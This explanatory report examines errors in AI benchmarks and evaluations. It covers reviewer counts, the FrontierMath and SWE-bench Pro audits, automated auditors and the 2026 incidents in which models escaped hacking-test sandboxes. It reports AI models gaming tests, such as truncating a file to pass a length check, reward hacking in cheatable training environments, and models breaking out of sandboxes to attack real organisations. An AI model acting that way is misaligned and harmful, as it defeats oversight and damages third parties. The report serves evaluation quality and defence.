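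Reviewers' instructions also affect which errors they catch. The two graded questions in 2024 were about vague descriptions and tests that reject valid work, so a reviewer who noticed a test that was too lenient had to think to report it in the free-text field. Reviewers who use the same form are likely to neglect the same things, even if there are thirty of them rather than three.

Some errors appear only when the code runs, so adding more people to read it won't catch them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones Epoch has validated on its own computers. Trying to run the other 16 once would probably have been more useful for finding their problems than having another person read them.

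Some errors are also harder to see than others, so a single value of p is only an average. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each error in one half of the visible errors and a 10% chance of finding each error in the other half. The average is still 50%, but three reviewers would find only 64% of the visible errors, compared with 88% if all were equally hard to see, and six would find 73%. The first reviewer finds most of the easy errors, and later reviewers mostly find the same errors again.

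### Inspection teams of one, two and four

Software engineers have directly tested the effect of team size. In the mid-1990s, developers at Lucent Technologies were writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, for a telephone switching system. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed 88 inspections of this code over 18 months.

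The researchers randomly chose whether each team would have one, two or four reviewers besides the code's author, drawn from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Each piece of code was usually about 300 lines. Some pieces went to two teams, and in some of those cases the author fixed the defects the first team had found before the second team began. Each reviewer first read the code alone, without a checklist, and wrote down any suspected defects. The reviewers then met the author to go through the code and decide which of these were real.

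Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers. Teams of four did no better than teams of two and took considerably more working time. Splitting four reviewers into two separate pairs didn't help either. Porter and colleagues suggest that an organisation could cut its teams from four reviewers to two without losing effectiveness.

This only partly fits the table, where the second reviewer adds the most. Reviewers on the same team seldom found the same defects while reading alone, and the typical inspection had no overlap. Under the formula, such a small overlap suggests a low p, in which case every extra reviewer should be valuable. At p = 0.1, for instance, two reviewers would find 19% of the visible errors and four would find 34%.

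Porter and colleagues think the meetings may explain part of the difference. Teams of four rejected a larger share of the suspected defects their members brought to the meeting, and some of those may have been real. However, two pairs that met separately found no more defects than one pair, so the size of the meeting can't be the whole explanation. Porter and colleagues also suggest that the code may have had few defects left to find. Chance is another possibility. Only 13 of the inspections used a single team of four and 26 a single team of two, and the pieces of code varied in how many defects they contained, so a modest advantage for four reviewers could have gone unnoticed.

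The finding that one reviewer is worse than two rests on even fewer cases, since only seven inspections used a single reviewer. Porter and colleagues dropped that arrangement early because it performed badly. Code from the early months had more defects, which should have made single reviewers look better, so the result is a little stronger than the small number of cases suggests.

For AI evaluations, the experiment is a reason to collect each reviewer's findings in writing before anyone discusses them. OpenAI's rule of taking the most severe grade had the advantage that nobody could argue a colleague out of an objection. But the author will have to sort through many false alarms. At Lucent, only 13% of the suspicions reviewers noted while reading alone turned out to be defects that affected how the program worked. More than a third concerned style and ease of maintenance, which Porter and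 colleagues would leave to automated tools or fixed standards.

They concluded that rearranging teams was unlikely to improve inspections much, and that better techniques for finding defects would matter more. The experiment covered one project in one company. Its reviewers inspected ordinary program code, so it provides no direct evidence about wrong answer keys or badly chosen goals.

### Experts with five minutes per question

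When checking an answer key, a reviewer's knowledge and time may matter more than the number of reviewers. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and its developers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. Questions could go forward only if leading AI models failed to answer them, and about 13,000 met this condition, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the benchmark's contributors.

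Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields examined the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor improve it. In the second, the organisers and expert reviewers approved the questions they wanted to include. Several qualified people had therefore reviewed each question in the final set, but they did not have to verify the whole explanation behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes.

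A specialist may need an afternoon with the literature to discover that a biology answer is wrong. A reviewer with five minutes is unlikely to find such an error, and adding more reviewers only partly makes up for the lack of time. If three hurried reviewers each have a 15% chance of spotting an error, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 39%. One reviewer with enough time to have a 50% chance does better.

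The difficulty test made matters worse, because it removed sound questions far more often than ones with wrong answer keys. Imagine 1,000 proposed questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and AI models that correctly answer 90% of the others. The test removes 855 sound questions and leaves 95. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones stay in, because the models' correct answers don't match the wrong keys. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about a third before any reviewer sees them.

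In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse used one of these agents and independent experts to check 321 questions. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The verdict on the other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question. FutureHouse also blamed the way the developers had selected questions.

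Scale AI responded with its own checks, according to a later update to the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. Phan and colleagues now report an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, from two rounds of audits on samples of the questions. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed.

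The 18% and 25% figures differ only because they use different rules for combining verdicts, so an error rate means little unless the auditor states the rule. The gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 30% is harder to explain. An expert can agree with an answer that some published paper contradicts, and published papers can be wrong. Both groups also had a stake in the result, since FutureHouse had a tool to demonstrate and the benchmark's developers had a reputation to protect. Even by the lowest estimate, 18% of the answers in these subjects were in dispute after reviewers with relevant degrees had checked them. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, also contained errors that its expert reviewers had missed.

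### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro as a successor. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI warned that the new benchmark wasn't perfect, but recommended it mainly because models seemed to have memorised less of it.

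The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* raised an objection based on an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. Many of the tests barely checked what the task asked for. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. Another task came from a program whose "is not one of" function behaved exactly like "is one of". The program's developers later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests, so an agent passes only if its code gives the wrong answer.

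In May, Datacurve released a competing benchmark and a critique of SWE-bench Pro. It had reviewed 30 random tasks from each benchmark and run ten model configurations on them, three times each, according to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026). Datacurve found that SWE-bench Pro's scorers were wrong in about a third of the runs it examined, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve had an obvious interest in that result, but OpenAI soon reached a similar one.

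In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked all 731 tasks in a coding benchmark and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, which gave 249 (34.1%). OpenAI put the overall share at about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives a simple example in which the task description asks for one space but the hidden test requires two.

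The engineers had to judge each task from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. This is a sensible precaution, since five people who start from the same analysis are closer to one reviewer than to five. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

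But the engineers saw only the tasks the filter had flagged. If the filter missed a fault in any of the other 445 tasks, all five engineers missed it too, and that fault counts toward s in the formula. A random sample avoids this problem. The LessWrong audit had one human reader and covered only 100 tasks, but every task in the benchmark was equally likely to be chosen.

The scores suggest that lenient tests, memorised solutions or lucky guesses helped models pass some broken tasks. The best model on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If only 200 are broken, it must still have passed at least 56. Removing broken tasks from a benchmark can therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it.

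OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports.

### Small teams and large organisations

There is much less evidence on the size of an organisation than on the number of reviewers. In a team of one or two people, everyone may have helped write the evaluation, leaving no independent reviewer. With the values in the table, a first independent reviewer finds 35% of errors, while a fourth adds only 4 percentage points to what three can find. A small team that swaps reviews with another small team therefore probably gains more than a large team that adds another reviewer.

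Large organisations can find reviewers more easily. Five of the 11 reviewers in the Lucent experiment came from other projects, and the compiler team called in six more developers for one or two inspections each, mostly in busy periods. But the reviewers had other work to do, so the inspection meeting typically took place 10 or 11 working days after the request.

Each person in a large group may also take less care because others are checking the same thing. The formula leaves this out because it keeps p the same for any number of reviewers. If p fell from 0.5 for someone working alone to 0.1 for each member of a group of six, the group would find 47% of the visible errors, slightly fewer than the 50% found by one person working alone.

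In the Lucent data, reviewers in teams of four each found about as many defects while reading alone as reviewers in teams of two, so there was no sign that people read less carefully in the larger teams. However, each reviewer filled in a personal form, and a researcher attended 125 of the 130 meetings, so reviewers knew that someone would see what they had contributed. People who click "approve" on a shared page have less reason to be thorough. A team can copy the Lucent arrangement with little effort by asking each reviewer to record separately what they read and what they found.

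People also rely on earlier checks, sometimes for more than those checks covered. Brand and Denain were confident in SWE-bench Verified because the maintainers of each software project had accepted the original fix and three reviewers had then examined every task. But the maintainers had judged whether a fix was good enough for their own software, and had no reason to ask whether a stranger could work out from the problem report what the tests required. Similarly, when two organisations run an evaluation together, each may think the other has checked the settings.

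One remedy is to give each reviewer a different part, such as the answer key, the scorer or the sandbox. Nobody can then assume that a colleague has covered it, and each part can go to someone with the right knowledge. But each part then has only one reader. Suppose three specialists each find 80% of the visible errors in their own part. Three general reviewers who each read everything, with p = 0.5, would together find 88% of the visible errors. The specialists would find more errors overall only if their knowledge also made more errors visible. If it cut the invisible share from 30% to 10%, they would find 72% of all errors, while the general reviewers would find 61%.

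## Can AI reviewers find errors that people missed?

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred advanced mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson report in *FrontierMath* (2024) that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem to check the answer, look for ambiguities and rate the difficulty. Second reviews of a random sample still found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

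In an audit that used AI to look for faults, Epoch found errors in 42% of the benchmark's 350 problems. In June 2026, it corrected 135 of them and removed 12 more.

### The FrontierMath audit

Until 2026, Epoch AI had little reason to suspect so many errors. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate of the error rate as 7% rather than 1 in 20. By October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

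The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a few more faults found in January 2026. For one problem in Tier 4, the hardest group, the scorer had rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models. Another Tier 4 problem and one of the public examples had mistakes in their wording. Several models had correctly answered the public example as written, so someone who checked their "wrong" answers could have found the mistake earlier.

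On 11 May 2026, in a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but planned a thorough human review before it released new scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June, with the changes that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists:

| Group | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
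|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final share is higher than the one-third flagged in May, perhaps because the earlier figure covered only fatal errors or because the human review found more errors. The changelog gives the number of corrections but not the number of flags that people rejected, so it doesn't show the false-alarm rate.

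The second reviewers probably missed most of the errors in the problems they checked, because bad luck in choosing the subsample can't explain the low 2024 estimate. Suppose the subsample had only 20 problems, one of them with an error. If 42% of all problems were faulty, a random 20 would include at most one faulty problem only about once in 3,500 tries. If the true rate was 42%, reviewers who found errors in 5% to 7% of problems caught between an eighth and a sixth of the faulty ones. This figure is rough, because Epoch added problems after 2024 and may have applied a stricter standard in 2026. Reviewers likely missed errors because they lacked time. Solving a problem from scratch could take days, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution instead can repeat the author's mistake.

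Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected problems but their ranking stayed similar. This would be expected if the errors were spread evenly and had lowered every model's score by about the same proportion.

The errors did more damage to conclusions about what AI couldn't do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that existing models would solve at most 70% of the Tiers 1–3 problems, no matter how many times it reran them. It allowed 10% for errors and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably beyond those models. By then, models had solved 165 of the 290 unpublished problems at least once, leaving 125 unsolved. The audit later found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, so nearly all of the unsolved problems could in principle have been faulty. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version in June.

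### How an automated auditor works

BenchGuard is the tool that found the misnamed heart-signal file and the other ScienceAgentBench faults. Its developers, Tu and colleagues, describe its procedure in detail. For each task, the program gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the scoring script and the setup of the computing environment. The model compares all four in a single call and follows six steps:

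1. Work out from the instruction what the agent has to produce.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line, checking its data, method and output format.
3. Trace the scoring script, checking that it tests what the instruction asks for and accepts every valid format.
4. Look for missing, contradictory or impossible requirements in the instruction.
5. Look for wrong file paths, missing software, and limits on time or network access.
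6. Merge duplicate findings and write the report.

In the fourth step, the model should report choices the agent cannot discover, such as a statistical threshold that appears only in the reference solution, and ignore anything the agent could find by opening a file, such as a column name. In the sixth step, two findings count as one if a single fix would remove both.

Each finding goes into one of four categories (reference solution, scoring, instruction or environment), which have 14 subtypes in total. If a fault could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, the model must classify it as an instruction fault. Tu and colleagues chose this default because task authors usually leave a choice unstated rather than program it wrongly, but it will also raise the number of instruction faults in the tool's statistics.

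For each finding, the model cites the supporting lines, suggests a repair, rates the severity and gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the fault is real. The program drops findings with confidence below 0.3 and labels those at 0.8 or above "Confirmed". The label is misleading because no person has confirmed the findings at that stage, and Tu and colleagues warn that the confidence scores aren't calibrated probabilities. ScienceAgentBench's authors later agreed that 12 reported faults in the benchmark were genuine.

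The ScienceAgentBench team has since released a repaired version. Across five reported combinations of model and measure, four scores rose by up to 2.0 points and one fell by 1.9. The twelve confirmed faults in 102 tasks therefore had a small effect on these averages, although some had made a task impossible.

### Experts and models on the same 50 tasks

BIXBench is a better test of BenchGuard than ScienceAgentBench, because experts had already revised 17 of the 50 tasks without the tool's help. Phylo, a company that employs several of the BenchGuard researchers, published the revisions. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues, 21 of which were missing or ambiguous instructions. They then had five models audit all 50 tasks.

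| Auditor | Experts' issues matched exactly (of 24) | Findings reported | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | $3.64 |
| Any of the five | 20 | 383 | $14.38 |

The five audits together took less than 12 minutes. The researchers used another model to match the findings to the experts' issues, then checked every exact match by hand. With two other models as judges, the total fell from 20 to 19 and 17, so the hit rate is between 71% and 83%, depending on the judge.

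In five tasks, the models also found apparent faults that the experts had missed. In one, the question is about a jackdaw but the answer key seems to describe a zebra finch. In another, the scorer deletes a minus sign. In a third, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions, and all five models flagged this. Tu and colleagues suspect that the experts passed over this one because the program's author had a scientific reason for the removal. The researchers checked all five cases by hand but call them only possible faults.

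If all five are real, the experts found 24 of the 29 known problems and the models found 25. Both shares are probably too high, because the list leaves out problems that neither group noticed. The models were also much cheaper, although people still had to sort through their findings.

Of the 383 findings, 111 matched an expert's issue at least partly and 24 pointed to the five new cases. The other 248 (65%) were mostly of little use, and included scoring complaints with no demonstrated effect on a score, disputes over defensible scientific choices, and requests for information that the harness already supplied. The researchers sorted all 272 unmatched findings in less than an hour, or about 13 seconds each. Many were duplicates from different models, and most were easy to dismiss.

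Requiring models to agree would cut the false alarms but miss more of the experts' issues. Only 11 of those issues were matched by at least three of the five models, compared with 20 matched by at least one. Better tools may be an easier way to improve the results. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which followed the same procedure while exploring the benchmark's files, matched 20 issues on its own, and Anthropic's Claude Code matched 14. On ScienceAgentBench, Claude Code did better, matching 10 of the 12 faults to Codex's 7.

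Giving the models more evidence had mixed effects. When the researchers added summaries of agents' runs on BIXBench, Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 11 matches to 16, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8. With only 24 issues, some of these changes may be due to chance.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro also compared an AI-assisted review with reviews by teams of engineers on the same tasks. But neither study compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same items, a comparison that would show how much each adds to the other.

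### Audits of failures and audits of passes

Whether an audit raises or lowers a score depends partly on which results it covers. ELT-Bench tests whether agents can build data pipelines. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent extracts data from several sources, loads it into a central database and transforms it into specified tables. A table passes only if every column matches the answer key.

In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 46 of the benchmark's 203 tables (22.66%). They suspected that the benchmark was flawed, because models did far better on related database tasks. They therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, source data, answer key and agent's work for every task in which the agent had produced tables that failed.

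For each of the 660 rejected columns, the model looked for a database query that would reproduce the answer key exactly. In 630 cases it found one and ran it to confirm the match. Comparing that query with the agent's showed how they differed, and the instructions usually showed which was right. No reasonable query reproduced the other 30. For example, one column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", but the key marked users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th.

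A data engineer then read all the model's reports and judged that the benchmark was at fault in 218 of the 660 columns. In 156 of those, the scorer had rejected an equivalent answer, such as a growth rate written as 0.0441 instead of 4.41%. Zanoli and colleagues rewrote the scorer and removed the 30 columns with irreproducible answers. The same agent's score rose to 66 tables (32.51%), and the score of a second agent using the same model rose from 41 tables to 66. The new scorer alone accounted for 15 of the first agent's 20 extra tables.

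To test the new scorer, three engineers compared a sample of answers with the answer key, without knowing how the old or the new scorer had marked them. The sample included 20 answers that only the new scorer had passed, and the engineers accepted all 20 by majority vote.

Three engineers tested the model's proposed corrections to the 30 bad columns by writing their own queries without seeing the model's. Any two engineers agreed on 57.8% of the columns on average, but they agreed with the model on only 36.7%, so Zanoli and colleagues discarded the columns instead of correcting them. The model could show that an answer key was wrong but couldn't supply a reliable replacement. By contrast, the engineer who read the model's finished reports didn't correct any of the diagnoses. Writing an independent answer takes longer than reading a report, but it can expose disagreements that a reader would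 not think of.

*TESTJACK*, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a way to audit passes on a coding benchmark. An AI agent compares a repair that passed the benchmark's tests with the prompt, one requirement at a time, and writes a new test if it suspects a failure. TestJack keeps the test only if the reference solution passes it. A second AI agent then checks that the prompt asks for the tested behaviour. A repair that fails any valid test loses its pass.

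In one example, an agent had to make a compressed file smaller. The benchmark's test compared only file lengths, so the agent's code cut off the last byte, which made the file shorter but broke it. A test that decompresses the file catches this.

Yao and colleagues applied TestJack to 4,487 repairs that had passed on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Datacurve's DeepSWE. It overturned 1,545 of these passes (34.4%), which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. A cheaper version audits a random sample of repairs and then runs the resulting tests on the others for the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this version found 72.4% of the failures that the full version found, at 15.4% of the cost.

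A repair can go from passing to failing because it overlooks one special case, so the lower figure doesn't mean that a third of the passing code was useless. Professional developers' code might also fail some of these tests. The reference solution can't serve as a comparison, because TestJack discards any test that solution fails.

That rule also prevents TestJack from finding errors in the reference solution. In the SWE-bench Pro task where "is not one of" behaves like "is one of", a test for the correct behaviour would fail on the reference solution, so TestJack would discard the test.

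The ELT-Bench audit examined only rejected work, so it could only raise the score, while TestJack examines only accepted work and can only lower it. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, but five of the passes and five of the failures are mistaken. Its true score is still 50%, but correcting only the failures would give 55%, and correcting only the passes would give 45%. An evaluator with a limited budget would get a fairer estimate by auditing a random sample of both.

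### Anthropic's review of its training environments

AI companies also need to check the tasks they use for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. These tasks, called environments, have the same parts as an agent evaluation, including a prompt, a sandbox and a scorer. A scorer that accepts cheating makes evaluation results misleading, and when it is used in training, the model learns to cheat.

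Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model on 80 of its real environments that were open to cheating. In simulated tests, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete a task. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

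By spring 2026, automated tools reviewed all of Anthropic's environments before and during training, but a person had to decide on each issue they flagged. Employees were producing environments faster than the company could vet them, and faults began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before returning to training.

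During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults such as broken tasks, wrong settings and opportunities to cheat. It had to fix each one before it could return. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer than necessary. It gives no figure for how often this happened. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

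### Why reviewers dismiss valid flags

Anthropic doesn't explain the wrong dismissals, but they would be more likely if a large share of the auditor's flags were false alarms. That share depends on both the auditor and how many tasks are faulty. For illustration, the table assumes an auditor that flags 80% of faulty tasks and 20% of sound ones.

| Share of tasks that are faulty | Valid flags per 1,000 tasks | False alarms per 1,000 tasks | Share of flags that are valid |
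|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 336 | 116 | 74% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |

Epoch believed that most of the AI reviewer's flags were valid, but that share therefore depends as much on how many errors FrontierMath contained as on how accurate the reviewer was. On a benchmark with fewer errors, the same tool would mostly raise false alarms. A person who has just dismissed ten false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next flag. If the AI flags 80% of the faults and people wrongly dismiss a quarter of those flags, the process catches 60% of the faults.

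An error flagged by an AI reviewer is harder to dismiss if it comes with evidence that a human reviewer can run. TestJack supplies a test that the reference solution passes and the agent's work fails, and the ELT-Bench auditor supplied a query with its output. BenchGuard's findings cite lines of code, which is enough to show that a file name is wrong but less convincing in a dispute about statistical method.

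### Mistakes that AI authors and AI reviewers share

Adding AI reviewers helps less if they all overlook the same things. Based on their individual results on BIXBench, the five BenchGuard models would together have matched about 95% of the issues experts found if each model had missed issues independently. They actually matched 83%. The difference is about three issues, and some issues may be harder for any reviewer, human or AI. All five models missed an ambiguous use of "frequency ratio", for example.

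The math benchmark FrontierMath provides some evidence from problem-solving. Epoch AI pooled six groups of model runs in October 2025 and found that, of the 165 problems solved by any group, 140 were solved by at least two. Epoch took this as a sign that models from different companies have similar skills. ChatGPT Agent stood out by solving 14 problems that no other group solved, and it was the only one that could search the web. If the same pattern holds for reviewing, giving a model a new source of information may catch more errors than adding a model from another company.

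The risk is greater when AI has also written the evaluation. At Inspect Evals, for example, contributors could use a coding agent both to write an evaluation and to produce most of the quality reports on it. A model that misreads a requirement can repeat the error in the prompt, the reference solution and the scorer, making the three consistent with one another. BenchGuard looks mainly for inconsistencies between such parts, so it could miss the error. A second copy of the same model may also misread the requirement in the same way. The BIXBench results don't measure this risk, because human experts wrote that benchmark.

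Formal proofs remove the need for a human or AI judge to decide whether a proof is valid. In a later benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures, Epoch AI has models write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. But someone has to translate each conjecture into Lean first, and a valid proof of a mistranslated conjecture would still pass. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the 68. Epoch used AI to translate the other 18 and reviewed the results, but it warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain.

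### Models that review their own tests

In the ELT-Bench audit, one Claude model reviewed another's failures, and the reviewed model's score rose by almost ten points. Nothing in the study suggests favouritism, and the engineers who approved the new scorer's decisions didn't know which answers had gone from fail to pass. Without a blind check like this, an outsider would struggle to tell a fair correction from a lenient one.

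Bias can arise even if the reviewing model has no preference about the result. Suppose a model answers every question in a benchmark and flags those where its answer differs from the answer key. People then correct the flagged keys that are wrong. Each correction in the model's favour raises its score, while wrong keys that match its own mistakes never come up for review. Another model that answered those questions correctly is still marked wrong. Using several companies' models as reviewers reduces this bias, except where the models make the same mistakes. People can look for the remaining errors by checking a random sample of the questions on which the models and the key agree.

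An audit can also reveal a private test to the companies whose models will later take it. All but 12 of the FrontierMath problems are private, and when Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2, it used a different company's servers for data security, according to Epoch AI's old changelog. An ordinary test run sends a model only the questions, but an auditor like BenchGuard also needs the reference solution and the scorer. A benchmark's owner therefore has to trust the company that hosts the reviewing model with the answers.

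## Why did no one notice that sealed tests were connected to the internet?

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests AI models' hacking abilities for their developers before release. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the public internet during its tests and broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic and OpenAI say their models were told there was no internet access. The earliest known case happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover the problem until late July.

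### What happened in the tests

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluator builds a simulated network for an invented company and hides a piece of information, called the flag, on one of its machines. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag. Developers remove many of the model's usual safeguards for these tests to measure what it can do without them, so the sandbox is the main protection for everyone outside it.

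Anthropic found the problem because of another company's accident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a separate test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber evaluations on 23 July and stopped running those evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, all involving Irregular's environments. In one, a model took data from a real company's database. In another, a model published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. In the third, a model broke into an unrelated company's application. Before publishing the report, Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

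| Company | When the tests ran | When the public learned of them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April onwards | 30 July (9 September for the January case) |
| Google | May | 18 September |
| Meta | Early July | 5 August |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | 4 August |

OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that all the affected developers heard about the problem in late July. Meta's case is less clear. Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* reports Meta as saying that Irregular notified it immediately after the incident, while EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) dates the test to early July. If both are right, Irregular knew about one case before Anthropic began its search. But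 Meta may have meant that Irregular notified it as soon as Irregular found out.

Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent view of their models. Irregular was independent of the developers, but there is no sign that anyone independent of Irregular had tested its environments. Each of its four large customers could assume that Irregular, as the specialist, had built the sandbox properly, and so not check it themselves.

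### A setup that two organisations understood differently

Anthropic supplied the prompt and Irregular supplied the environment, and each could have passed a review on its own. The prompt stated plainly that there was no internet access, and an environment with internet access is normal for some hacking tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. Somebody had to compare the prompt with the environment to find the contradiction.

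Anthropic blames both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding", which are different faults. If Irregular meant to close the connection and failed, its engineers could have found the mistake by checking their own work, but if they thought the connection was supposed to be open, they could have checked the setting carefully and still approved it.

Reports differ on whether the internet access was a mistake. EconoTimes, citing a Bloomberg interview, reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests. Irregular also told The Wall Street Journal that Google's model wasn't supposed to be able to get online. But Sabin reports that an unnamed source told Axios the tests typically had internet access, and that Irregular and the developers weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. Both accounts could be true if they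 describe different tests.

The companies' accounts also differ on how many scenarios had the fault. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. If several scenarios had open connections, the cause was more likely something they shared, such as a template or a default setting, and fixing one scenario wouldn't have been enough. Irregular says it has fixed all known issues.

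A contract wouldn't necessarily have helped. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that customers and testers already know how to agree on targets, excluded systems and conditions for stopping. But those terms depend on the environment working the way both sides think it does. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup with its customers. For internet access, that document would need to state the intended setting, who tests it and when.

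### The search for a real company with the same name

Irregular says it normally checks whether the name of a fictional company belongs to a real company or website. In one scenario, its engineers missed a real domain with the same name because the site wasn't widely known. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. Models from other developers made the same mistake.

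Irregular attributes the miss to "human oversight" and doesn't describe how it searched. A web search can easily miss an obscure site. Looking up the name in domain registers is more reliable, although somebody has to try all the likely endings, such as .com and .io. Even if the name is unregistered, anyone can register it the next day. Irregular now recommends repeating the search before each run.

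An evaluator could avoid the problem by using an address that ends in .example or .test, since internet standards reserve those endings so nobody can register them. But a model would probably recognise the target as fictional, which could change how it behaves.

A perfect name search would not have prevented most kinds of incident. The model that published the software package wasn't looking for a company with a matching name, and neither was the model in the third incident, which scanned about 9,000 outside targets when it couldn't reach the intended one. In two of Google's three cases, the model looked up the fictional company's name and found login details that gave it access to other companies, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. A name search is a useful second layer of protection, but a closed network would have prevented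 all of these cases.

### Reading a setting and testing it

A run may not follow its configuration file even when the file is correct, as when the reasoning setting never reached the host of gpt-oss. Missing settings are even harder to spot. If the isolation controls were never configured, as Lahav says, the file may have had no incorrect line for a reviewer to notice.

Testing whether a sandbox is connected to the internet takes seconds, whereas the runs in Anthropic's incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Before each run, the harness can start a small program inside the sandbox that tries to contact a server the evaluator owns on the public internet. The program should try both the server's name and its numerical address, because a sandbox may block one and leave the other open. If either attempt succeeds, the harness doesn't start the model.

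A failed connection attempt is reassuring only if the server was working at the time, so the evaluator also needs to run the same program on a machine with internet access. If that machine connects and the sandbox doesn't, the sandbox is blocking access to the server. The sandbox may still allow traffic to other destinations, such as a public software library, so the program should try several.

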